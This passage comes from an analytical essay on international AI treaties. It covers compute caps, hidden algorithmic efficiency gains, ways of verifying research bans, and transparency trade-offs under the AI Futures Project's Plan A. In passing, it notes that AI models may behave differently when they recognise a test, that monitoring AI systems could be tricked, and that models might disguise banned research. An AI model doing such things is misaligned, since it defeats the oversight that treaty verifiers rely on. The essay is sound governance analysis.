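A cap could still slow progress by leaving researchers with less compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which experiments are the only thing that limits discovery. They measure AI ability by its time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and the efficiency of algorithms, A, improves according to

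dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments and β and λ are positive constants. The first factor allows for ideas becoming harder to find as A rises.

Under this equation, the long-run growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E. Algorithmic progress therefore keeps its pace only while researchers get more compute every year. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth of research compute would also halve the growth of the time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, and project that AI systems would manage month-long tasks about four years later than if the past trend continued.

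An agreement could stop the growth of experiment compute altogether. The equation then implies that

A(t) = A0 × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β),

where A0 is the efficiency at signing and g is its yearly growth rate at that time. Efficiency keeps improving, but more slowly each year. To see the size of the effect, take β as 1, a value chosen only for simplicity, and start from the threefold rate, which makes g equal to ln 3, about 1.1. After two years, efficiency has risen 3.2-fold instead of ninefold. The breakout time of 38 months drops below a year in month 24 instead of month 12.6. Even in a model that makes compute the only limit on discovery, freezing the experiments therefore buys the agreement about eleven months.

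The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked its prediction that the time horizon rises in a straight line with training compute on logarithmic scales, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The line fitted fairly well, but they do not consider the result decisive because it rests on two families and the trend flattens somewhat at the top. The check also covers only the link between training compute and ability, and the assumption that matters for a cap, that experiments limit discovery, remains untested. Compute and the number of AI researchers both grew while the time horizon was rising, so their effects are hard to separate in the historical record.

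Progress can continue after compute stops growing if the number or skill of the researchers also matters. Whitfill and colleagues show this in an appendix, where they add human labour to the equation. The growth of A then depends on a weighted average of the growth in compute and in labour, and the main result holds only if both slow down together. They also assume there is no rapid rise in efficiency from AI systems doing the research themselves. That possibility matters under an agreement that lets people keep using existing AI systems, because those systems might be good enough to help with the research.

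Barnett's catalogue is the best evidence on the other side, but it covers a period when few researchers worked under a cap. If its trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks a cap at those levels might slow progress by then, though those levels would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Innovations may be using more compute because researchers have used up the ideas that need little of it, or only because companies gave researchers more chips. Barnett's data can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and a cap would slow progress much more under the first.

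A cap on chips would most likely slow the discovery of better methods somewhat, but much less than it would slow the building of larger models. Researchers would keep finding ideas they can test on a few chips, and inspectors would have trouble detecting that work. Researchers would find methods whose benefits appear only in very large runs more slowly, or not at all.

Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a hard limit on training runs would hold up better than the MIRI draft assumes, and the case for also banning research into better algorithms would be weaker. It also concludes that *AI 2040: Plan A* would hold up less well, because the parties let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while trying to hold back algorithmic progress, and scale-dependent methods are easier to notice in larger runs. In Forethought's example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer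 by 2026, somebody would soon notice it, because even a badly built one would beat an LSTM a hundredfold.

### Gains that arrive when the limits lapse

An agreement that delays better methods may only postpone the fall in required compute until the agreement ends. *Overhang* is the usual word for the capability that developers could quickly add once a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause permanently delays progress by two years. In the other, developers soon catch up to where they would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two but does not know where.

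In the 38-month example, suppose that a cap slows the yearly fall in breakout time from threefold to 1.9-fold and lapses after two years, when the breakout time is 10.8 months. If algorithms then catch up fully, the breakout time soon drops to 4.2 months, which is what it would have been without the cap. If progress instead resumes at the threefold rate, the drop takes about ten months. These figures assume that the violator's stock stays at 100,000 chips, and they leave out the declared data centres that a state could use if it left the agreement openly.

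Scale-dependent methods make catch-up more abrupt, because researchers can find them in small runs during a pause and apply them in large runs afterwards. Forethought points out that a method that cuts compute threefold today might cut it a hundredfold if discovered later, when runs are larger. Suppose that, in a test, a new method halves the 10^22 FLOP (the MIRI draft's approval limit) that an older method needs, and that its advantage grows with scale as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. At the example's 5×10^27 FLOP, the new method would cut the compute needed about 80-fold, and the breakout time would fall from 38 months to about 15 days. This is an extreme case, because most of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested showed no such growth. But researchers could not tell from a small test which kind of method they had found.

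AI Impacts infers that developers would probably not recover the whole delay after a pause, because they would miss the benefits of doing large runs and building stronger models. A developer learns from each large run how to do the next, so a jump to a run a hundred times larger would probably waste much of the compute. Stronger models also bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and user data, all of which speed up later progress.

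The speed of catch-up also depends on how the limits end. AI Impacts argues that fast catch-up requires a sudden end, for example because a treaty expires, a government repeals its rules, or a developer evades them. If the parties raise a ceiling gradually, developers would take up delayed methods over several years. A covert project with enough hidden chips can use methods discovered during the pause without waiting for the limits to end, so for the breakout calculation the delayed gains count from the day someone finds the method.

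## Whether efficiency gains made after signing can be hidden

To apply the breakout formula, the parties to an agreement must estimate the required compute from the methods they know about. If one party finds a better method and doesn't tell the others, the true requirement falls while the others' estimate stays the same. A chip cap does not rule this out, because researchers have discovered many important methods with only a few chips.

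A party could try to hide its research, including the people, experiments and records involved. It could try to hide the resulting method, such as a new design for part of a model or a better rule for adjusting its weights. It could also try to hide a large training run that uses the method on enough chips to reach a new capability.

A more efficient training method is harder to detect than a large training run or the research behind the method. A large run needs a building full of chips and the electricity to power them. Research needs fewer chips, but it also needs skilled people, who might tell colleagues or family. The finished method may be only a few lines of code or an idea that one person can remember. A party can keep it for years while obeying every limit on chips and training runs, so even an accurate count of its chips would not reveal the method.

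Better training data is somewhat easier to notice, because the spending on a large dataset might attract attention even if the data did not.

### An undisclosed fivefold gain

Suppose the parties estimate that a violator would need 12 months to break out, and that they would need six months to detect the attempt and respond. One party's researchers then find a method that cuts the required compute fivefold, and the party keeps it secret. Its breakout time is now

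12 / 5 = 2.4 months.

The party has not added a single chip, and the others still believe they have twice the warning they need.

An undisclosed efficiency gain of a factor s shortens the breakout time from T to T/s. The parties still have enough warning only if s is at most T/D, where D is the warning time they need.

| Estimated breakout time | Largest undisclosed gain if the parties need 6 months | Largest undisclosed gain if they need 12 months |
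|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | none |
| 24 months | 4× | 2× |
| 36 months | 6× | 3× |
| 60 months | 10× | 5× |

A minimum training time reduces the effect of efficiency gains. If three of the 12 months were fixed, a fivefold gain would leave 4.8 months instead of 2.4, which is still less than the six months needed.

The party could use its secret method on hidden chips, or it could leave the agreement openly and use its declared data centres. In the worked example, a state with a million declared H100-equivalents would need 116 days to reach the forbidden capability without the method and 23 days with it. The other parties would see it expel the inspectors, but they would have just over three weeks to respond when they expected almost four months.

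Single discoveries, such as the Transformer and reasoning training, have given gains of fivefold or more. Without such a discovery, the whole field takes 17.6 months to make a fivefold gain if the requirement falls threefold a year, and 8.4 months if it falls tenfold. A small secret group would normally need longer. Scher and colleagues therefore worry more about sudden discoveries. If the requirement fell steadily by threefold a year, the parties would have plenty of signs that their agreement was weakening, but a major innovation might come with little warning.

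The effect is smaller in Gan's model of a pause, because research there speeds up less than in proportion to compute. Suppose a secret gain helps the follower's research as much as five times the compute would. That equals 13.9 months of the model's compute growth, so the follower's catch-up time would drop below the critical 6.89 months in month 5 instead of month 18.9. The leader would still plan around month 18.9 and would do too little monitoring, since Gan finds that a follower with a shorter catch-up time takes more monitoring to deter. In one of Gan's cases, deterring a follower that catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

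A secret gain also makes hidden chips harder to find, without the inspectors knowing it. In the worked example, inspectors who know that a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips for 38 months can concentrate on sites of that size. After a fivefold gain, 20,000 chips would be enough. The survey *How to Catch a GPU* identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold for concern falls. The parties would normally lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but they can't adjust it for an improvement they don't know about.

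### The research ban in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would deal with this problem by restricting four kinds of research under Article VIII of their draft: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. A division of the agreement's technical body would sort restricted work into a controlled category, which it would monitor, and a prohibited one. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help with it in another country.

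Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that without a ban, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Barnett also thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers a failure of those restrictions difficult to reverse, and the resulting algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make people forget a method.

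The line between banned and permitted research would be hard to draw. The Transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, which a regulator might well have classed as an application. The draft would have each country set up a secure channel through which researchers could report discoveries that turn out to fall under the ban, and the reports would go to the international body. The other parties would then know about the discovery and could correct their estimate of the breakout time. But this depends on the researcher recognising the discovery's importance and on the government passing the report on.

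### Medium-sized runs as a gauge of progress

The draft also gives the parties a way to notice progress made despite the ban. If inspectors reviewing the code of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP found an unfamiliar technique, it would be evidence of restricted research. The technical body can also take copies of the trained models, and a separate article provides for testing them.

Suppose a certain test score takes 5×10^23 FLOP to reach at signing, and a few years later a model reaches it with 10^23 FLOP. The compute needed for that score has then fallen fivefold, and the parties can recalculate the breakout time. Scher and colleagues say only that such monitoring would keep the technical body "(somewhat) up to date".

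The gauge detects only methods that developers use in declared runs, and a party with a secret method has a strong reason to keep it out of those runs. The measured fall in required compute is therefore a minimum, and the actual fall may be much larger for the best-informed party.

The gauge could also miss scale-dependent methods that nobody was trying to hide. For example, a method might cut compute fivefold at 5×10^27 FLOP, with an advantage that grows with scale as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. At 10^24 FLOP, the largest run the draft allows, its advantage would be about 26 times smaller, so it would need about five times as much compute as the old method and would look like a failure.

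### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the fullest study of how to verify such a ban. Scher, who is also first author on the MIRI draft, leaves open which research an agreement should ban and asks how governments could check that nobody is doing it. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company that generally obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources who act on their own. He describes 28 mechanisms, grouped by target. Five of them are preventive and do not verify anything in the usual sense.

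| Target | Mechanisms | What they could observe | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants | People who know about a project, its recruitment and spending, and its records | A small project that nobody reports |
| Declared organisations | 12, including automated code review, resident auditors and advance registration of research plans | The code, experiments and staff of known laboratories | Work done elsewhere |
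| Declared chips | 5, including review of training code and monitoring of what AI models are asked to do | New methods in training runs, and AI models doing banned research | Anything on undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and methods | 3, including limits on AI that can do AI research | Little directly, since they restrict who has the means to do research | Models and methods that a party already holds |

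A covert project is the hardest kind to find because inspectors don't know where to look. Intelligence agencies would start with the people and organisations most likely to do the research and look for signs such as chip rentals and hiring. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

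The draft also allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country per year, and a country would have to open a site within 24 hours. However, each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Scher's later paper describes a stronger model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which parties have no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, though no party has ever requested one. An inspection can reveal experiments or records but not what a researcher remembers.

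Declared organisations are the easiest to watch. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving existing models but would have to accept monitoring. Scher proposes that an AI system should scan all their code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors never see the rest. Inspectors would still have to check that every scan took place and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Scher also suggests stationing auditors inside the companies full time, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978.

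Monitoring declared chips mainly helps detect the hidden use of a secret method, which is easier than finding the method itself. MIRI reports that its researchers have built a classifier that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption. Scher proposes also reviewing the training code for new methods. This could catch a covert project that does its research on a small secret cluster and then uses a large monitored one for the final run. The project could still use its method on chips that nobody has found, or on declared chips after openly breaking the agreement.

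The review would catch improvements in training data less reliably. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a model was trained on, but Scher thinks these need more work before inspectors could rely on them. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a prohibited improvement, for example by limiting the share of AI-generated text.

### Which mechanisms look strongest

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated code review and monitoring of AI use, and he finds reviewing training code especially valuable. Whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements of compliance could start soon, but verifying chip use first needs a good deal of research. MIRI calls whistleblower protection the obvious place to start because it requires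 no new technology.

Scher left out the least promising ideas and ranked the rest within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. He ranked sting operations last among the ways to find covert projects, just below lie detectors. The United States requires polygraph tests for everyone at the CIA and the NSA, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal might prompt an investigation.

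He also sees limits in mechanisms that he ranks higher. One is to have several employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way. This costs little, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent violator. Testing AI models for unexplained improvement can only show that something needs further investigation, because researchers can't predict well how capable a model will be from the compute, data and algorithmic skill used to build it. Newer models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

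Scher ranked the mechanisms without testing them, and he is uncertain how easy it would be for countries to verify a research ban. He thinks the hardest problem is a secret data centre that could run both experiments and AI models working on research. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, writes that enforcement and international verification "may be challenging". Their shared view is weak confirmation because they are colleagues who want an agreement of this kind. But wanting one gives them a reason to overstate how well verification would work, so their doubts carry more weight.

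### How much a ban would slow research

Even a ban that inspectors could not fully verify might slow the search for better methods. Scher expects that if such research became illegal, investors and most researchers would leave the field, and total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

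The effect on the compute requirement depends on how much each unit of effort contributes. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of effort, the relation Gan assumes for research compute, a field working at a tenth of its former effort would progress at about a third of its former pace.

| Remaining research effort | Time to a fivefold gain if the requirement fell 3× a year before the ban | Time if it fell 10× a year before the ban |
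|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| 10% | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 7 years |

If progress were proportional to effort, the times at 10 percent would be those in the last row. On either assumption, a ban that most people obey would extend the life of an agreement by years. But the table describes average progress by everyone still working, and one lucky discovery could shorten these times. It also assumes that the remaining effort comes from scattered violators, whereas a government seeking an advantage could put much more than its share into its own programme.

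### Tracking the people who could do it

Scher and colleagues think research restrictions may be verifiable partly because few people can do the research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Many people believe that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. In a 2025 interview David Luan, who led Amazon's laboratory for general AI, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget for building a frontier model. Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, about a million work for the most relevant chip companies, and perhaps tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. In his 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

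Governments could keep track of a significant share of a population that size. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, and monitor where they are employed. The researcher's home state could observe the interviews. The draft's precedent is a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful, paid work. Barnett thinks a government would have difficulty recruiting top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

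Employment records would show that a well-known researcher had left a public job, but not what the person was doing now. Interviews would help if the researcher told the truth or contradicted what others had said. Neither would reveal a method that a researcher had worked out earlier and not mentioned.

The small number of experts also helps a violator. If, as Luan estimates, fewer than 150 people could lead the work of building a frontier model, a secret programme might need only a few of them. A tenth of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies would be 500 people, more than three times Luan's figure, so tracking would have to account for nearly everyone in the core group. A government might be able to track a few hundred people, but it could hardly track the tens of thousands in Scher's overall estimate, some of whom might have the next important idea.

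This makes the people inside a project the best source of information about it. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests paying them as well. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower could reveal all three hidden things, including a method that no longer leaves any physical trace. But someone has to know about the project, be willing to report it, and have a safe way to do so, which is less likely in a small group. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large efforts with many researchers and AI chips, but concede that it might miss a few researchers using ordinary hardware, for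 instance to develop an alternative to today's AI methods.

### Classified programmes and researchers who move

Governments do some of their research in secret for reasons unrelated to AI, and they are unlikely to open all of it to a rival. Barnett points out that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified AI programmes. Even if no such programme exists, the other parties cannot confirm that, so each side might suspect the other of having a secret method and begin looking for one itself.

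The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons give some reason for optimism, because both sides accepted intrusive inspection despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles and launchers, while someone who inspects research has to understand it and may then take a useful method home. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's model leaves out this danger and counts only the resources used for monitoring, so it probably understates how much a country would lose by having its research inspected. Automated review could reduce the danger if it reported only violations, but each side would have to trust the software.

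Researchers may also move to a country that has not signed or does not cooperate with tracking. Barnett says this would undermine interviews. The draft is meant to limit the problem by bringing in nearly every country and denying AI chips to those that stay out, but a researcher who moved to one of those countries could still work on ideas that need few chips. The other parties would get some warning from employment records showing that the researcher had left, but they could no longer ask about the work.

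### Research done by AI systems

Whistleblowing, interviews and tracking experts depend on people doing the research. Scher and Thiergart argued that companies might automate algorithmic research relatively early, because it is intellectual work and developers can directly use a better training method in their next run. Scher now expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect.

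A covert project now needs both experts and compute for most research, but Scher writes that it will need only compute once AI systems are good enough. Such a project might have few human members who could report it or whose absence anyone would notice. Scher adds that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Barnett concludes that restrictions on human researchers would become far less effective. However, inspectors could monitor AI systems closely without the legal and moral objections raised by monitoring people.

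Such monitoring would work only on chips that inspectors know about. A classifier could scan requests to every declared model and its answers for banned research, though users or the models themselves might disguise the research. Running a model takes few chips, so Scher thinks scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. An agreement could also restrict declared chips to a list of approved models. The nearest precedent is copy protection for films and music, which has a poor record.

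The parties could instead try to prevent AI systems with this ability from being built. Scher gives the example of a rule limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training text, combined with a maximum score on tests of AI research. But no one can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, because further training or better instructions may bring it out. Stopping the spread of capable models would also help, since a covert project needs a capable model's weights as well as unmonitored chips. Scher doubts that companies could protect those weights from a well-resourced state.

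Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so monitoring their use was less urgent. They warned that monitoring would become harder the longer AI advanced before an agreement, and might become impossible. A research ban would therefore be easiest to verify if the parties signed it while AI research still required human experts.

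## Whether to publish or guard efficiency gains

If every laboratory had to publish its research as it went along, each party would see the others' efficiency gains and could calculate the breakout time correctly. But a covert project could use every published method on its hidden chips. If laboratories guard their methods instead, the covert project learns less, and rival governments have to guess how far the required compute has fallen.

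The most detailed attempt to deal with this dilemma is Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040. In the group's scenario, it would arrive in 2030 without a deal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the deal would work by slowing research, making AI laboratories more open, and spreading power over more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that its members give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

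Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets companies keep training stronger models. Both governments would move their chips into data centres that the other side can audit, and would raise a shared limit on capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, reports the Plan A group's estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent that a covert project might hold.

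### Four ways to treat research

The group considers four options for research. All four require that both governments can check compliance without trusting each other, and that companies protect their models' weights even from hostile states.

The group recommends total research transparency. Companies would run their experiments and training in special data centres, and anyone could request the code, the results and the reasoning of the AI systems working there. Weights and some of the training data would stay in a database that no human can read. Limiting outgoing traffic to about one megabyte per second would protect the weights but hardly protect methods. Sending a one-terabyte model would take eleven and a half days even with the whole channel, while sending the description of a new architecture might take a second. A covert project would therefore learn almost every new algorithm immediately.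 The other parties would too, and since anyone could buy computing time in the same data centres, outsiders could measure how far the required compute had fallen.

Under filtered transparency, researchers and chips would be inside a security boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Only finished weights, reports that both sides have approved, and the researchers could leave. A covert project would learn methods mainly from what researchers remembered after going home. The other parties would learn about gains from the auditors' reports, which could in principle give the size of a gain without the method, for instance that a declared run had matched an older model with a fifth of the compute. The parties could then correct their estimate of the breakout time, but a covert project would also learn from the report that a fivefold gain was possible.

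Algorithmic security would close that gap by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave the site or send anything out, because someone could hide secrets even in an innocent-looking report. A covert project would learn very little, but so would the governments, which would have to trust auditors they could not hear from. The governments could test the finished models but would not know which methods were used to build them.

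The last option is to ban AI research that needs a lot of compute, as the MIRI draft does and as happens in the scenario for about six months in 2029. Inspectors would check chips and buildings without seeing code. The declared laboratories would make no large-scale discoveries for a covert project to copy, but the other parties would no longer see how far the best algorithms had advanced, and would miss discoveries made elsewhere on a few chips.

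The group guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. Its members are not security experts, and they call these figures very rough and would like such experts to make better ones. Some progress would not leak even under total transparency because it consists of large datasets that would stay in the closed database.

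The group chose total transparency mainly because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, whose author assesses AI companies for the evaluation organisation METR, gives an example of what outsiders miss today. METR sent four companies a questionnaire about the risk of losing control of their models. It had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the plans. An evaluator in that position would be unlikely to discover an efficiency gain that nobody had thought to ask about. The author concedes that total transparency would wipe out enormously valuable company secrets and much of the United States' lead over China.

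### When openness helps and when it harms

The group's guesses fit into the breakout formula. Let q be the share of gains that reaches the covert project, counted in halvings of the required compute. The project's breakout time is then

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−q × t/h).

If half of the efficiency gains leak, the compute requirement takes twice as long to halve for the covert project as for the declared laboratories. The table applies this to the 38-month example.

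| Option | Share that leaks | Breakout time after 2 years, 3× a year | Below 12 months, 3× a year | Below 12 months, 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 8.7 months | month 18.8 | month 9.0 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13.5 months | month 26.8 | month 12.8 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 28 months | month 90 | month 43 |

These figures, which make openness look like a mistake, assume that research moves equally fast under each option. The AI Futures Project expects openness to slow research, because a company that has to share every discovery at once gains little by racing to make it. Total transparency would have to cut the pace of progress by 30 percent to give as much warning as filtered transparency, and by about 80 percent to match algorithmic security. An 80 percent cut would turn a threefold yearly fall into a 1.26-fold one. Nobody has measured how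 much publication would weaken the motive to race for discoveries. One critic thinks the group overlooks the advantage of being first to use a method. Another points out that researchers in the past made rapid progress while publishing their results, and cites the Transformer as an example.

The table also assumes that the parties know the true compute requirement. Suppose that in one year American laboratories find methods that cut the required compute to a quarter, and Chinese laboratories find different methods that cut it to half. If both sides guard their methods perfectly, an American covert project with 100,000 chips has a breakout time of 9.5 months, and a Chinese one has 19 months. The Chinese government knows only its own methods, so it thinks the American project would also need 19 months. If both sides publish, and the gains multiply, each project needs 4.8 months and both governments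 know this.

If the parties need six months to detect a violation and respond, publishing the efficiency gains does harm, because the agreement was still safe while the gains were guarded. If they need twelve months, the agreement had already failed without the Chinese government knowing. Publishing reveals that failure, but the parties benefit only if they act on it, for example by searching harder for hidden chips or responding faster.

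Parties that cannot see each other's methods could allow for a secret gain by dividing their estimate of the breakout time by a safety factor s. Their agreement then lasts

t = (h / q) × log2(T0 / (s × D))

before the cautious estimate falls below the warning time needed, D. Under total transparency they could leave out s but would have a larger q. Comparing the two lifetimes removes h, so the answer does not depend on how fast algorithms improve. In the 38-month example, with D at 12 months, total transparency lasts longer than filtered transparency if s has to be more than 1.4, and longer than algorithmic security if s has to be more than 2.5. With a starting margin T0/D of ten instead of 3.17, the thresholds are 2.0 and 6.2. An agreement with a long breakout time can therefore afford more secrecy.

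This comparison overstates the case for openness, because a covert project could still keep secret what it discovers on its own chips. It also understates the case for filtered transparency, because honest reports from the auditors would let the parties use a smaller s.

The harm from publishing also depends on who violates the agreement. A state whose own companies discovered a method probably has it already, so guarding the method keeps it only from the other parties. Publication mainly helps a rival, or a third country with hidden chips and weak laboratories.

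### Growth through chips instead of algorithms

The AI Futures Project would rather companies found fewer new methods, because the methods would leak and a covert project could copy them. Under Plan A, the participating governments would hold back algorithmic progress, and most of the improvement in AI would come from larger training runs on more chips, which a covert project cannot copy. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) had already argued that compute is a better point of control than data or algorithms, partly because governments can detect it and keep others from having it.

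The group also expects some methods to spread much more easily than others. New architectures and better optimisers are easy to communicate. Huge libraries of training environments are hard to spread because a covert project would have to steal or rebuild them. Methods that engineers design jointly with a particular chip are also hard to spread, since they may run badly on other hardware. The group counts gains that depend on scale as hard to spread too, and would steer companies towards all three. However, scale-dependence would not hinder a violator that trains at the scale the forbidden capability requires.

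Suppose the parties let the permitted frontier grow until effective compute is a hundred times larger. The table compares two ways to do this for a state that starts with 100,000 hidden chips and a million declared ones.

| How effective compute grows 100-fold | Breakout time, hidden chips | Breakout time, declared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before any growth | 38 months | 116 days |
| 100 times more declared chips | 38 months | 28 hours |
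| 100 times better methods, 67% leak | 53 days | 28 hours |
| 100 times better methods, 14% leak | 20 months | 28 hours |

Growth in AI capability that comes from more chips does not help a covert project. If the state can take full control of the declared data centres, they become equally dangerous whether the growth comes from more chips or more efficient algorithms.

One branch of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The project's 0.25 percent share of the world's stock is towards the low end of the 0.1 to 1.4 percent that the group thinks China could divert. In the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors says that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the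 deal. The author gives it about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

A reader of the scenario asked why a covert project should take over ten years to do work that the leaders would have finished in one. The group answered that compute drives progress and the project has very little. The breakout formula allows a rough check. With a thirtieth of the compute, one year of work takes 30 years if methods don't improve. If the compute the project needs fell threefold a year, a well-timed run could finish in about four years. For the project to need a full decade, the requirement could fall only about 1.4-fold a year. With 67 percent leakage, that means holding efficiency gains at the declared laboratories to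 about 1.6-fold a year.

This does not refute the group's own model, which treats research in much more detail. But the estimate of a decade depends on a pace well below the 2.7-fold central estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023, and far below the rates for catching up with existing models. Regulators would have to hold progress to that pace year after year by judging individual methods. One commenter illustrates how this could go wrong with an imaginary Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset meant to make its model more pleasant to use. A lenient regulator approves the work. Some academics then sense that the model has also become smarter, but the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did.

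### The chips that remain if the deal fails

Tom Davidson objects to the growing stock of declared chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares letting it grow to halting a fire at a city's gates and then filling the streets with flammable wood. As he reads the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040 it could take less than a day.

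Forbidden methods would also accumulate. Companies would publish their algorithms and governments would then forbid the dangerous ones, so a defector could start using all the forbidden methods at once. The defector would already have more chips, and its compute requirement in the breakout formula would drop immediately. If the forbidden methods together cut that requirement tenfold, the 28 hours in the table would become less than three. Growth through algorithms would leave no such reserve of unused methods, because the declared laboratories would already be using the gains.

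Under a repost of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader replied that some steps take time regardless of compute. A team that has to wait a week for the result of a trial cannot shorten the wait by buying chips. This is the fixed period F in the breakout formula, and it makes a one-day explosion doubtful. But if an agreement's members need six months to respond, they would still be too late, since even an explosion lasting several weeks would be over by then.

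The AI Futures Project replies that the response to a violation could be made very fast. Each side would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, and each side's chips would stop working without regular permission from the other. That might reduce the warning time needed from months to days. Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation that quickly, and doubts even more that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres too.

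Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, which would freeze the number of chips and let capability grow slowly through better methods. If it went badly, the parties could add chips later, whereas it would be hard to persuade anyone to destroy valuable data centres. He admits that methods would leak to covert projects, and that large models reasoning in readable text are probably safer than small, efficient ones that don't. To counter the leaks, he suggests better security and the same kinds of hard-to-copy methods that the AI Futures Project favours. He is not sure which plan is safer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario proposes a similar variant called Plan A*, and thinks heavy limits on chip supply could by themselves often gain 15 to 30 years.

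The author who gave the covert project a 10 percent chance of success also gave the deal about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or badly weakening by 2040. If those estimates are right, growth through chips protects against the less likely failure and makes the more likely one worse. But the 10 percent is low partly because of the limits on algorithms, so the comparison is not quite fair. A member of the group points out that a covert project with 100,000 chips gains little advantage while the legal frontier keeps moving. Under a ban, it might improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold over a decade and overtake everyone. This favours some growth over a freeze, but it does not settle whether that growth should come from chips or algorithms.

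### Restricting what researchers may publish

Several commenters think Plan A has the wrong policy on ideas. One argues that limiting giant data centres will not be enough if researchers can publish freely, because somebody may publish a learning method that needs only modest hardware. The commenter wants penalties for sharing new AI knowledge, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. The precedents are American restrictions on publishing about military radar and nuclear weapons.

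Defenders of the plan reply that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small laboratories are unlikely to find such a method. This is weak support, because the figure matches the 89 percent of Gundlach and colleagues, which leaves out better data and post-training. One defender, who helped write the plan, adds that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that such designs are hard to find.

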